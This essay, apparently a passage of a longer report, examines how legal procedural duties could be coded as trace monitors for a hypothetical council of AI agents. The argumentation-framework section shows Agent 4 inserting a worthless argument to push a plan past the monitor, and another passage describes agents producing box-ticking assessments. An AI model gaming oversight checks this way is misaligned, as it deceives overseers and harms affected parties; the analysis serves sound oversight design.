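The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". His example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers can't remove all such doubts in advance because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered how much quiet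 to give up so that children can play with toy cars.

People who apply the rule can wait until the toy car turns up and then think about what the rule is for, but a program needs a test in advance. The council's programmer might define a cut-off as pressure falling below 1 bar. If the repair reduces the pressure to 1.2 bar and the clinic's machines need 2 bar, the council can stop the machines without giving notice, and the monitor will correctly report that no cut-off took place. The programmer would have decided whom the notice clause protects by choosing a number, possibly one from an engineering manual.

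The programmer could instead have the program refer anything between 1 and 3 bar to a person. This leaves the unclear cases to human judgement, but somebody still has to choose the two limits, and they may not suit a clinic with unusual machines.

### Experiments in coding the same law

According to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), people who code law long assumed that they could translate it more or less literally, but recent research casts doubt on this. One way to test the assumption is to have several people code the same law and compare the results.

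Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested this kind of translation with speed limits in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They gave 52 programmers the speeds that a Toyota Prius had logged on an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. The programmers worked separately, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, and each had two weeks to write a program that issued tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the contrast between following the letter of the law and following its intent. Another group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

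For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The number depends largely on what counts as one offence. If a car logs its speed every second, three minutes of speeding could be one offence or 180. The number also depends on how far over the limit a driver may go before getting a ticket. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that most police officers allow 5 to 10 miles per hour, and that programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than an officer would.

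The council's limit of 40 tool calls has the same problem, although it looks like the easiest clause to code. If a search times out and the software retries it four times, that could count as one call or five. The clause also doesn't specify whether the limit applies per proposal or per day. Two careful programmers could defend different readings and write monitors that disagree about whether Agent 5 broke the rule.

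*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that compared the code three legally trained research assistants wrote for sections of Australia's Copyright Act. They had up to 7.5 hours for each week's work and used a language that marks rules as obligations, permissions, prohibitions or exemptions and allows one rule to override another. In the first week, they coded four exceptions to copyright, including those for study and parody, without talking to each other. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on a list of terms, and then separately coded three other sections.

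Witt and colleagues measured how much each pair of coders had in common, before and after tidying up differences in naming and format. These are the averages:

| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on terms probably helped a lot, but it is hard to tell how much with three coders and different sections each week. The figures for rules probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the comparison matched the text of the rules. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two that always give the same result. One coder used a "not" to exclude computer programs from a right, while another wrote a separate exception that overrode the main rule. Running all the coders' rules on the same cases, as the speeding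 study did, would have shown how often the outcomes differed.

Three coders can also agree on a reading and all be wrong, because in Australia the courts decide what a statute means. Witt and colleagues warn that even restructuring a rule to suit the programming language can change its meaning. Such errors spread quickly once a system is running. Their example is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which automatically matched data to find people who had received too much welfare. Because of legal errors in the system, the government demanded payment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people didn't owe. The resulting settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

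Adding a lawyer to the team had disappointing results in an American experiment described in *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024). Fifteen teams turned part of a bankruptcy statute into an online advice tool. Nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The statute lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including child support, student loans and debts from fraud. Student loans can be cancelled only in cases of "undue hardship".

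Lawyers agree that each debt needs separate treatment, so this part of the statute should have been easy to code. Only two of the fifteen tools got it right, one from each kind of team. Some computer scientists thought people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. The law students generally understood the statute, but the flowcharts and outlines they used to explain it left gaps, and half of them took no part in testing. No team noticed the errors in its own tool.

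The results for "undue hardship" were different. Six of the nine teams without a law student asked users whether they would suffer it. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six teams with a law student saw that the phrase was ambiguous. Five made the courts' tests more definite by reading them strictly, and the sixth referred users to a lawyer. The participants were students and recent graduates who had at most five hours, so a professional team might do better. Still, the strict readings suggest a bias toward narrow tests, which are easier to code than open ones but hurt the people who need the exception.

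### When nobody can waive the rule

Even a correct translation of a written rule can remove people's discretion not to apply it. Suppose the clinic's email fails and its objection arrives ten minutes after the council's deadline. Notice was on time, so the rule about late objections doesn't apply. A sensible human chair would accept the objection anyway, since the delay affects no one else, but a monitor that enforces the deadline would reject it.

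The designers could have written an exception for email failures only if they had thought of it beforehand. Woodrow Hartzog, one of the researchers behind the speeding study, told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires people to predict the circumstances before the law takes effect. In ordinary law enforcement, an officer or a judge can respond to them afterwards.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), by the same four researchers, develops this into a general argument. Lawmakers often write laws expecting officials to apply them with some leniency. A town that sets a speed limit of 30 because it expects the police to ignore anyone driving at 35 has, in practice, chosen 35. A camera that enforces 30 exactly therefore applies a stricter law than the town wanted. Programmers can add a tolerance, and many red-light cameras allow a grace period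 of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But a tolerance only moves the threshold, so it doesn't help a driver who enters the junction a full second late to let an ambulance through.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or punishment) should preserve human judgement, and even some inefficiency, at another stage. In the council, the monitor might detect late objections automatically while a person decides whether to exclude them. This adds delay and requires somebody to be available whenever an objection is late.

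The council could instead let its agents waive the deadline by vote, just as they might suspend the notice rule when a main bursts. That would restore some discretion, but an agent that always voted against waivers would still be following the procedure perfectly.

Discretion can also be unfair. A chair who accepts the clinic's late objection may turn away a tenants' group that was equally late, and the group may never learn that the clinic's objection was accepted. If the council logs every request for a waiver with the reason and the result, someone can at least compare the two cases.

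### When precise rules are worth the trouble

Whether a council should write a precise rule depends partly on how often it will use the rule. The usual account comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as "do not drive at an excessive speed", leaves much of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody must decide in advance what is required, but a standard takes more work to use, because a judge must decide this in each case and people must guess the decision beforehand.

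A simplified version fits in one line. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each to one case. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases n satisfies

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a precise rule about low pressure takes 100 hours to write and 0.1 hours to apply, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 2 hours to apply. The rule starts to save time overall after 90/1.9 cases, or about 47. If low pressure affects a clinic twice a year, reaching that number takes over 23 years. A quorum rule is much quicker to write and the council uses it at every vote, so it starts to save time almost at once.

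When a council is deciding whether to write a rule, the number of similar cases matters more than the total. A thousand objections that all raise different problems would be little help in writing one, because each would need its own answer. The council can also decide case by case at first and write a rule later, for example if it keeps deciding that hospitals and clinics need two days' notice. Kaplow observed that precedents do something similar in the courts.

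Model judges change the calculation because they reduce the time needed to apply a standard. If a model judge cut the time per case in this example from 2 hours to 0.2, the rule would save time only after 900 cases. This calculation counts only the time spent reaching decisions. A complete comparison would also count the harm from wrong decisions, which can be large for either method.

Code also has advantages that the hours don't capture, including equal treatment. A program that checks the deadline for objections will treat a clinic and a brewery alike, whoever runs them. The researchers in the speeding study accepted that code runs without bias, but pointed out that it carries the biases of the people who wrote it. If the threshold for a "cut-off" suits breweries better than clinics, the program will put clinics at a disadvantage even though it applies the same threshold to both.

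A formal rule also lets people check in advance how it applies to them. If the council publishes its program, the clinic can enter the expected pressure and see whether it is entitled to notice. Under a standard, the clinic would have to ask for an opinion, and the council might later disagree with that opinion. The clinic gets this benefit only if it can use the program and the council runs the version it published.

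Coding a rule can also expose ambiguities early. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) argues that the step from legal text to coded rules implicitly contains an explanation of those rules. If coders write that explanation down, other people can dispute it. Comparing several people's versions also helps, since a single coder may never notice there was a choice to make. The council could have two programmers code the limit on tool calls separately and run both monitors on old traces. Any disagreement about retries would then come up before it affected a real decision, while nobody knew which agent or clinic would benefit from the answer.

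## Checking that affected parties were considered

Clause 4 requires the water council to consider everyone the cut-off affects. It is easier to check if it is split into three tests:

- **Identified:** the council worked out who the cut-off would affect.
- **Heard:** those people had a chance to speak, and the agents received what they sent.
- **Taken into account:** the council took their situation into account before it decided.

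Given a list of affected parties, a program can check whether the council identified and heard each one, but it cannot use the list to check whether the council took each party's situation into account. Courts have had to decide similar questions about officials, and their methods are a useful guide.

### Coverage conditions

Suppose the water company's records show 412 addresses on the main. Call this reference list R, and call the council's own list of affected parties L. The identification test is R ⊆ L, which means that everyone on R is also on L. If some are missing, the program can report the coverage:

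coverage = |L ∩ R| / |R|

A council that listed 400 of the 412 addresses would score 97%.

For hearing, the program applies this formula to every party p on L:

(¬vote) W (reply(p) ∨ expired(p))

The council may not vote until p has replied or p's time to reply has run out. That time starts when the notice arrives, so it never runs out for someone whose email bounced. A reply could still sit unread in an inbox, so the program should also check that every agent that votes has received the reply. It could use the causal graph that Palumbo and colleagues built, which links each vote to the messages that reached the voter.

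Coverage conditions like these require something to have happened for every item on a list. They catch failures such as a street the council skipped or an agent that voted without having received the clinic's timetable. But a shorter L makes the hearing test easier to pass, and an empty one passes automatically. Comparing L with R prevents this, but R can also leave people out. The water company compiled it to send out bills, so it lists the clinic as one customer, although the clinic treats 38 patients on a Tuesday and most of them live elsewhere. It lists a block of flats with a single meter as a landlord. The fire service, which needs the hydrants, may not be on it. A council could therefore contact all 412 addresses and score 100% without reaching most of the people who would miss their dialysis.

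### Who counts as affected?

Democratic theorists have a similar problem with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), many people credit the principle's modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could have absurd results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the outcomes affected them so much.

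People can influence a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray describe rules that require decision-makers to review how a decision affects people's interests as a weaker form of influence. Clause 4 is a rule of this kind.

Even the weaker form requires a way to tell who is affected. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin (2007) found that the obvious test, whose situation the decision actually changes, is circular. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the problem with a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. Under this test, nobody can tell whether A or B has the right to take part until the decision is made, but somebody has to take part in making it.

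The water council could run into this by accident. Say the crew can reach the leak by closing a north valve, which cuts off the clinic, or a south valve, which cuts off a primary school. The council proposes the north valve and hears everyone who would be affected. The clinic objects, so the council switches to the south valve. The school then loses its water without having had a chance to speak, even though the council heard everyone on its list, because the list was made for the north valve.

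Goodin's solution was to include everyone who could possibly be affected, whichever option wins. If O is the set of options under discussion and R(o) is the reference list for option o, then L must contain every R(o):

⋃ R(o) ⊆ L, for all o in O

A program can check this easily, and it would block the vote on the south valve until the school had been heard.

However, somebody also chooses O. If nobody suggests doing the repair at night, the list leaves out the neighbours whom the drilling would keep awake. The clinic would have preferred a night repair, but it can't argue for one unless it thinks of the idea itself. The crew could also spend those hours on a different main across the city, so everyone waiting for a repair there is possibly affected too. Goodin accepted that, in principle, this means virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything. He admitted that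 this was impractical and proposed looking for the best feasible approximation.

Lagerspetz objects that the principle doesn't determine which approximation is best, so the boundary has to be set on other grounds. If asking all of humanity is impractical, asking a whole country isn't necessarily second best, because the same reasons may count against that too.

The two also disagree about whether it matters if too many people take part. Goodin argued that people with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replied that real people vote on trivial interests and old prejudices, so a million outsiders could overrule the thousand people a decision affects. Under clause 4, outsiders have no votes and can't outvote the clinic, but they can send so many comments that the council misses the clinic's message. If the council invited comments from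 all 400,000 residents, the clinic's timetable might be one of 9,000 replies. The council therefore has to limit whom it invites to comment, and the trace should record who set the limit and why.

### Three ways to write the list

The simplest way to check that affected parties were considered is to use a fixed register. Britain's public sector equality duty is similar, although it lists characteristics instead of people. Public authorities must consider how their decisions affect people with eight "protected characteristics", including age, disability and race. The government's guidance, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), says that considering other categories, such as class or caring responsibilities, won't help them comply unless those categories are clearly linked to a listed characteristic. Authorities also don't have to assess options they aren't considering. The duty avoids Goodin's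 problem by fixing the list and taking the agenda as given.

A register is predictable and easy to check, but it leaves people out. A register modelled on the British duty would cover a disabled man on the fourth floor but not the daughter who looks after him and would have to carry water up to him. Registers also go out of date, so a clinic that opened last month may be missing.

People could instead have a right to add themselves. A program can check that the council deals with every request before it votes:

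G (request(p) → (¬vote W (listed(p) ∨ refused(p))))

The council should have to give a reason for each refusal. This helps people missing from the register, but only if they know about the cut-off and realise that it affects them. Few dialysis patients know which main supplies their clinic. Under the British guidance, an authority that lacks evidence about the people it affects is supposed to identify the gaps and fill them, within reason, rather than wait for people to come forward. In one of the guidance's examples, a local authority should have asked for more information after a homeless man and his doctor both told it about his mental health condition, but it didn't.

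A third possibility is to ask a language model who is missing. It might suggest the patients, the fire service and a laundry that washes hospital sheets. The council could test this on past cut-offs in which complaints revealed parties that nobody had listed. It would hide the complaints from the model and count how many of those parties the model named. If the model named 30 out of 40, its recall would be 75%, but only for the kind of party that complains. The test should also count useless suggestions, since agents may start to ignore a model that names 200 parties every time. Relying on the seven agents themselves to find missing parties would be risky, because groups of models tend to give similar answers and may all omit the same people.

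The three methods work better together. The register can set a minimum, the public and the model can add to it, and nobody can remove a party without recording a reason. After each repair, the council can compare the people who reported harm with the people on its list. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire" that should prompt an investigation when a decision harms people who had no influence over it. If a clinic lost its water and was never on the list, that is much better evidence of a gap than any coverage score.

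### "Due regard" and the Brown principles

A council that lists every affected party could still hear the clinic and ignore it. British courts address this problem through the equality duty, which requires authorities to have "due regard" to certain aims, such as eliminating discrimination. *The Public Sector Equality Duty* (Sales, 2010), a lecture by an English judge, calls these aims a "mandatory relevant consideration", meaning that officials must take them into account but can decide how much weight to give them. A court can therefore review whether officials considered the aims, without making the decision for them.

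For example, some local authorities tried to save money by restricting social care to people with "critical" needs. According to Shelter's *Public sector equality duty under the Equality Act 2010*, this was unlawful where an authority hadn't assessed how it would affect disabled people with "substantial" needs, but lawful where an authority had analysed the probable effects in detail.

The best-known account of what due regard involves comes from a 2008 case about the proposed closure of an accessible post office, summarised in Equally Ours' *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. The court set out six principles, most of which the case summary *Brown, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* quotes. Here they are, with the checks a program could make if the water council adopted them:

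| Brown principle | What a program could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers must be aware of the duty | Every voting agent had clause 4 and the list in its input | Whether the agent made any use of them |
| They must fulfil it before and during the decision | The assessment of effects comes before the vote | A decision the agents had already made off the trace |
| They must fulfil it in substance, with rigour and an open mind, not by ticking boxes | Very little, perhaps that different parties didn't get identical entries | Nearly everything |
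| They can't delegate it | Every voting agent received the assessment | Whether the subagent that wrote it left out something important |
| The duty continues | New information about a party leads to a review before the main closes | Changes that nobody reports |
| It is good practice to keep records | The records exist and have no gaps | Whether they are true |

On awareness, a program may do better than a court. A judge has to infer what a minister read, while a log can show exactly what text each agent received. Timing is also easy to check, as long as the trace is complete. The continuing duty fits the same pattern as the rule on replies:

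G (news(p) → (¬close U review(p)))

If the clinic reports on Monday that its backup tank has failed, the crew can't close the main until the council reconsiders.

Substance is the most important principle and the hardest to check. The courts have refused to cover it by requiring a written assessment. The judgment in *Brown*, available from The National Archives, states that the law did not require authorities to carry out an equality impact assessment. ICLR's *Rex (TZA) v A Secondary School* (2023) reports a similar ruling about a head teacher who permanently excluded a 15-year-old Black pupil with special educational needs. She had no document to show that she had considered the equality duty. The court held that she didn't need one, so a monitor that looked for a document would have wrongly reported a breach. She did need to have considered the duty before she finished making the decision,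 and the school's governors were entitled to believe her later account that she had.

The council has a stronger reason than the school to require records made at the time. The governors knew the head teacher and could judge whether she was credible. An agent asked a week later why it voted for Tuesday may have no evidence of its reasons beyond the trace the monitor reads.

But a document is also weaker evidence when an agent writes it than when a person does. Sales worried that authorities would protect themselves with "over-elaborate processes" that slowed everything down. That delay at least gives people a reason not to write assessments they don't need. Seven agents could write a long assessment for each of the 412 addresses in minutes, without any of the assessments affecting the vote.

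It helps to require specific answers. In a homelessness case described by Shelter, the Supreme Court told authorities to "sharply focus" on whether the applicant has a protected characteristic, its extent, its likely effect if the person is homeless, and whether the person is vulnerable as a result. In a later case, the Court of Appeal held that officers can't just assert that they considered the duty. Their decision letters have to show that they recognised these matters. The water council could have its own questions for each party:

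- What does it use the water for?
- How long can it manage without?
- What happens after that?
- What would reduce the harm?

A program can check that each question has an answer, that the treatment times in the answer match the clinic's timetable, and that each fact comes from a message or a lookup in the trace. An authority can't have due regard without gathering relevant information. In another case Shelter describes, the High Court found a breach because the government had not monitored data about accommodation for asylum seekers. The program's checks would catch an entry that reads "the council has considered the clinic's needs", but not agents that filled in every answer correctly after they had already decided.

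Courts also distinguish whether officials considered something from whether considering it would have changed the result. Shelter explains that when a landlord seeks to evict a tenant without having complied with the duty, the court asks whether it is "highly likely" that the landlord would have made the same decision anyway. If so, the eviction may go ahead despite the breach. Similarly, a council that takes the clinic's situation fully into account may still choose Tuesday, so an unchanged decision doesn't show that the council failed to consider the clinic.

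### Two consultations about one pipeline

Two Canadian judgments about the same project show what courts look for beyond good records. The Canadian government must consult Indigenous peoples before acting in ways that may harm their rights. In 2016 the federal cabinet approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline, and several Indigenous groups challenged the approval. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled in their favour in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada* (2018).

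The consultation would have passed most coverage conditions. The government gave the groups early notice and offered them funding to take part. It sent them draft notes of each meeting to correct, circulated two drafts of its consultation report, and wrote a separate appendix for each group. The court agreed that the process was generally well organised and that no requests for information had gone unanswered, but it still found the last phase "unacceptably flawed".

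The main problem was that the government's team wrote down the groups' concerns and passed them to the cabinet but said little in response. The Coldwater band, for example, feared for the aquifer that supplies its drinking water and preferred a different route. Officials promised to record the concern carefully but said that the National Energy Board, the regulator that had reviewed the project, decided such matters. Coldwater asked what the point of consultation was if it only produced a summary for the cabinet.

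The government also treated the Board's findings as settled and wrongly believed it couldn't impose extra conditions on the company. It didn't tell the groups how seriously it thought the project would affect them until November 2016, after most had already had their last meeting. They had two weeks to respond, and the cabinet approved the project before the end of the month.

The government consulted again and the cabinet approved the project a second time. Four applicants, including Coldwater, went back to court. In *Coldwater* the Federal Court of Appeal (2020) upheld the approval. These are some of the differences that an outsider could observe:

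| | First consultation | Renewed consultation |
|---|---|---|
| The team's mandate | Listen, record and report | Discuss concerns and agree to changes where appropriate |
| Extra conditions on the company | The government believed it couldn't impose them | The cabinet amended the conditions |
| The Board's findings | Treated as settled | The government accepted that it could go beyond them |
| Coldwater's aquifer | Coldwater would have had to prove that another route was better | The company had to prove its route was best, study the alternative and file a groundwater study by a deadline |

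The government also appointed a former Supreme Court judge to oversee the renewed process and published its report. More than 120 of the 129 groups the government invited supported the project or didn't oppose it.

The team's mandate is the most useful difference for an AI collective because a program can check it before any discussion starts. If the agent that reads objections can only file them, and the agents that can change the plan see only a summary, no agent can both read an objection in full and act on it. The program can inspect the agents' permissions to confirm that at least one agent that receives the clinic's full message can also propose another day. It can also check that the clinic sees the council's estimate of the harm in time to dispute it.

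A rule that the council must change something after an objection would be easy to satisfy with small concessions planned in advance, like the water tanker in run B. In the second case, the court cited the changes to the conditions as evidence that the process was not a rubber stamp, but it also stressed that consultation doesn't give anyone a veto or guarantee a particular outcome.

The two cases also aren't fully comparable, because in 2020 the court asked only whether the cabinet could reasonably conclude that it had fixed the earlier flaws. Critics quoted by Indigenous Watchdog argue that the court therefore reviewed the cabinet's assessment of itself instead of what had happened in the consultation. The court said, however, that it would have reached the same result under a stricter standard. It also warned that the signs of good consultation listed in earlier cases, such as written reasons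 and a chance to make submissions, are only indicators, and that what is enough varies by case. A council could therefore pass every check drawn from the table and still fail to consider the clinic.

The first case is more encouraging for anyone who wants to check a trace. Most of the evidence against the government came from its own meeting notes, whose accuracy nobody disputed. An accurate record can clearly show that consideration didn't take place, even though it may not prove that it did.

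### Agents that stand in for absent parties

Some affected parties won't or can't reply. The council could ask an agent to play a dialysis patient and argue against the Tuesday cut-off. This might be useful because the agent could ask how long a patient can safely wait between treatments, which the other agents might not have thought to look up.

Consulting an agent prompted to play a typical patient shouldn't count as hearing the patients. Lagerspetz argues that speaking for future generations is not a form of participation, because the people represented can't authorise their representatives, though he accepts that it might lead to morally better decisions. By this standard, an agent that has interviewed a patient and has the patient's permission to speak, like the pluralistic agents that Anthis and colleagues tested, could be a real representative. An agent with only a description of a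 typical patient in its prompt has no such permission, so it doesn't qualify. It may also be wrong about what patients think, since agents playing members of a group often misstate the group's opinions.

The trace can record whether a message came from an affected party p or from a stand-in. A message should count towards heard(p) only if it comes from p or from someone with p's recorded authorisation, and the system should label every other message as a stand-in's. A program can check the authorisation, but not whether the patient understood what the authorisation allowed the agent to do.

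Some people, such as a newborn baby in a house on the main, can't authorise anyone. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democratic procedures are about people's agency, so only agents (beings that can act for themselves) can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. Clause 4 doesn't give anyone a vote, so it can still protect the baby. A parent is the obvious person to ask. Where there is nobody to ask, a stand-in may be the best the council can do, and the trace should then show that party as considered but not heard.

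Stand-ins are also cheaper than real people and answer at once, so a busy council might stop contacting anyone else. One safeguard is to allow a stand-in only after the council has tried to reach the party and failed:

(¬standin(p)) W failed(p)

Here "failed" means the notice couldn't be delivered, or was delivered but got no reply in time. If the patient turns up later, the council should show them what the stand-in said and let them correct it before the main closes.

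## Checking that objections were answered

Clause 5 requires the water council to answer every material objection. Hearing the clinic isn't enough for this, because all seven agents can receive a message without any of them responding to it. A check for clause 5 has four layers:

1. The objection has a reply linked to it.
2. The reply comes before the vote.
3. The reply addresses the objection.
4. The reply is adequate, meaning that it changes the plan or gives a good enough reason not to.

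The rule that blocks the vote until each objection has a reply with the same identifier already covers the first two layers. Here are some possible replies to the clinic, all with the right identifier:

| Reply | Before the vote? | Addresses the objection? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for your message", sent on Wednesday | No | No | No |
| "The council values all feedback" | Yes | No | No |
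| "The repair will go ahead on Tuesday even if some customers are affected" | Yes | No | No |
| "A water tanker will supply the clinic" | Yes | Yes | No, if the tanker can't supply the 2 bar of pressure that the machines need |
| "A tanker with a pump will supply the clinic at 2 bar, and your technician has tested the connection" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is true |

A program can fill in the "before the vote" column, but it can't reliably fill in the other two. Comparing the wording of the reply and the objection doesn't help much, since a reply that copied out the clinic's timetable would closely resemble the objection without answering it.

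Structured replies help a little. The council could require whoever answers an objection to change the plan, dispute a fact, accept the fact but give a reason that outweighs it, or explain why the objection isn't material. A program can then check that a "changed" plan differs from the old one and that a disputed fact comes with a source. Somebody still has to read the source to see if it supports the reply.

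Even the link depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as one objection. The clinic might complain in its email that patients are booked for Tuesday, that the machines need steady pressure and that notice came too late to rebook anyone. If the council logs the email as a single objection, a reply about a tanker closes all three complaints. The council could send the clinic the list of objections it logged and ask whether anything is missing. It should also reply to objections it considers immaterial, because otherwise an agent could avoid answering the clinic's objection just by labelling it immaterial.

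### Arguments and attacks

The standard formal tool for exchanges of objections comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R ⊆ A × A is a set of attacks. If (x, y) is in R, then x attacks y. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, give the usual definitions for a set S of arguments:

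- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks another argument in S or itself.
- S defends an argument x if, for every y that attacks x, some argument in S attacks y.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends everything in it.

The clinic's case needs four arguments:

- a: Close the main on Tuesday, when the repair crew is free.
- b: The clinic treats patients on Tuesday, and its machines need a steady supply.
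- c: A water tanker will supply the clinic.
- d: A tanker can't keep up the pressure that the machines need.

Here b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Before the clinic raises d, the set {a, c} is admissible, because c attacks b, the only argument against a, and nothing attacks c. Once d is in the graph, {a, c} is no longer admissible, because neither a nor c attacks d. The admissible sets are now the empty set, {d} and {b, d}, none of which contains the Tuesday plan.

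An admissible set is a position that somebody could defend, and two such positions can conflict. To get a single verdict, the council could use grounded semantics, which *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) explains as a short routine. The routine accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects the arguments that those accepted arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues until nothing changes. Here it accepts d, rejects c, accepts b and rejects a. A monitor could run the routine before each vote and block any plan that the routine doesn't accept.

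Suppose Agent 4 adds argument e, "The council has an excellent safety record", and marks it as an attack on d. Nothing attacks e, so the routine accepts e, rejects d, accepts c, rejects b and accepts a. The monitor then lets the council vote for Tuesday. If e had been "The tanker has a pump that supplies 2 bar", the result would have been the same. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) points out that Dung's framework doesn't represent what is inside an argument. The framework therefore can't tell a good reply from a worthless one unless somebody first judges whether the attack is real.

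A bare denial is harder to handle. If e is "A tanker can keep up the pressure", then d and e contradict each other, so each attacks the other. The routine can't accept either, so all five arguments stay undecided and the vote has to wait for evidence. But {a, c, e} is admissible, because e attacks its own attacker. If the council required only that its plan belong to some admissible set, it could answer any objection by denying it. The grounded rule prevents this, but it lets an objector such as a brewery hold up the repair indefinitely by denying everything the council tells it.

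Existing systems differ in how they determine what counts as an attack. In ArgRE, where agents negotiate software requirements, this usually depends on the type of message. A critique attacks the proposal, and a refinement attacks both the proposal and the critique. Unless something else attacks the refinement, it wins even if it ignores the critique. A language model adds attacks only for conflicts that these rules miss. Independent evaluators rated ArgRE's justifications at 4.32 on average, against 3.07 for decisions that a model had merged without the graph of attacks. The graph probably makes decisions easier to follow, but the ratings don't show that the refinements addressed the critiques. *Rashomon Memory* (2026), a memory system for agents, instructs them to attack only when they have a genuine reason, but doesn't establish whether they do.

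Another approach is to have a model score each argument from 0 to 1. In one of the schemes described by Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, an argument with an initial score β and one attacker of strength v ends up with strength

β (1 − v)

Suppose a, b, c and d all start at 0.8. If the model gives the remark about the safety record 0.1, the Tuesday plan ends up at 0.30. If it gives the reply about the pump 0.9, the plan ends up at 0.63. Only the good reply gets the plan above a pass mark of 0.5. This is the right result, but it depends entirely on the model scoring the two replies correctly.

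The arithmetic doesn't always improve on the model's own judgement. Han and colleagues tested how well several methods predicted outcomes, such as which side won, in six collections of debates and discussions. An existing method of this kind was right about 65% of the time, while a model that simply read the debate was right 74% of the time. Their own method, which builds the arguments around what each speaker said, reached 78%. These figures measure how well each method predicts the outcome, and people can win debates even when their answers are bad.

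### The American duty to respond

American administrative law has a requirement much like clause 5. Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to "significant comments". According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, this duty isn't exactly stated in the underlying statute and developed mostly in the lower courts.

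Courts usually judge an agency's explanation by the test in *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and it can't ignore an important aspect of the problem. Judges may not replace the agency's judgement with their own. An adequate reply from the council would therefore be one that a reasonable decision-maker could give, even if the clinic or a judge would have chosen another day.

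The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how a reply can fail this test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed one plan to reduce ozone pollution from 23 states. It chose the pollution controls by working out where extra spending would stop producing much improvement, assuming the plan would cover all the states. Commenters warned that if some states dropped out, the EPA would have to redo the analysis. The EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states. Twelve states then dropped out, accounting for over 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

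The Court suspended the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, because they were likely to win. The clause showed that the EPA knew about the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA hadn't explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. The council's third reply in the table, which promises to go ahead even if some customers are affected, has the same fault.

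The EPA published a fuller explanation after the hearing, but the Court didn't consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to the record that existed when the agency issued the rule. This supports a strict check that replies to objections come before the vote.

The case is less encouraging about checking whether a reply addresses an objection. The Court split 5–4. The majority held that commenters don't have to use the same words as a later lawsuit, as long as they raised the objection in substance. The four dissenters read the comments more narrowly. They also thought the EPA's method didn't seem to depend on the number of states, so the objection may not have been important enough to need a reply. Nine judges had months to read the same record and still disagreed about whether anyone had raised the objection, so a model judge's yes or no on that question can't be trusted as much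 as a quorum count.

### Rough consensus and unresolved objections

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has no formal members, so it can't easily hold votes. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. The group may reject an objection but not ignore it, and it must give the objector its reasons. The chair judges whether the group has truly considered the issue, and the objector can appeal.

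Rough consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. Suppose a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. Now suppose an objector who has already had a good answer recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat the objection. If the chair asks them for new information and they have none, the chair can still find rough consensus.

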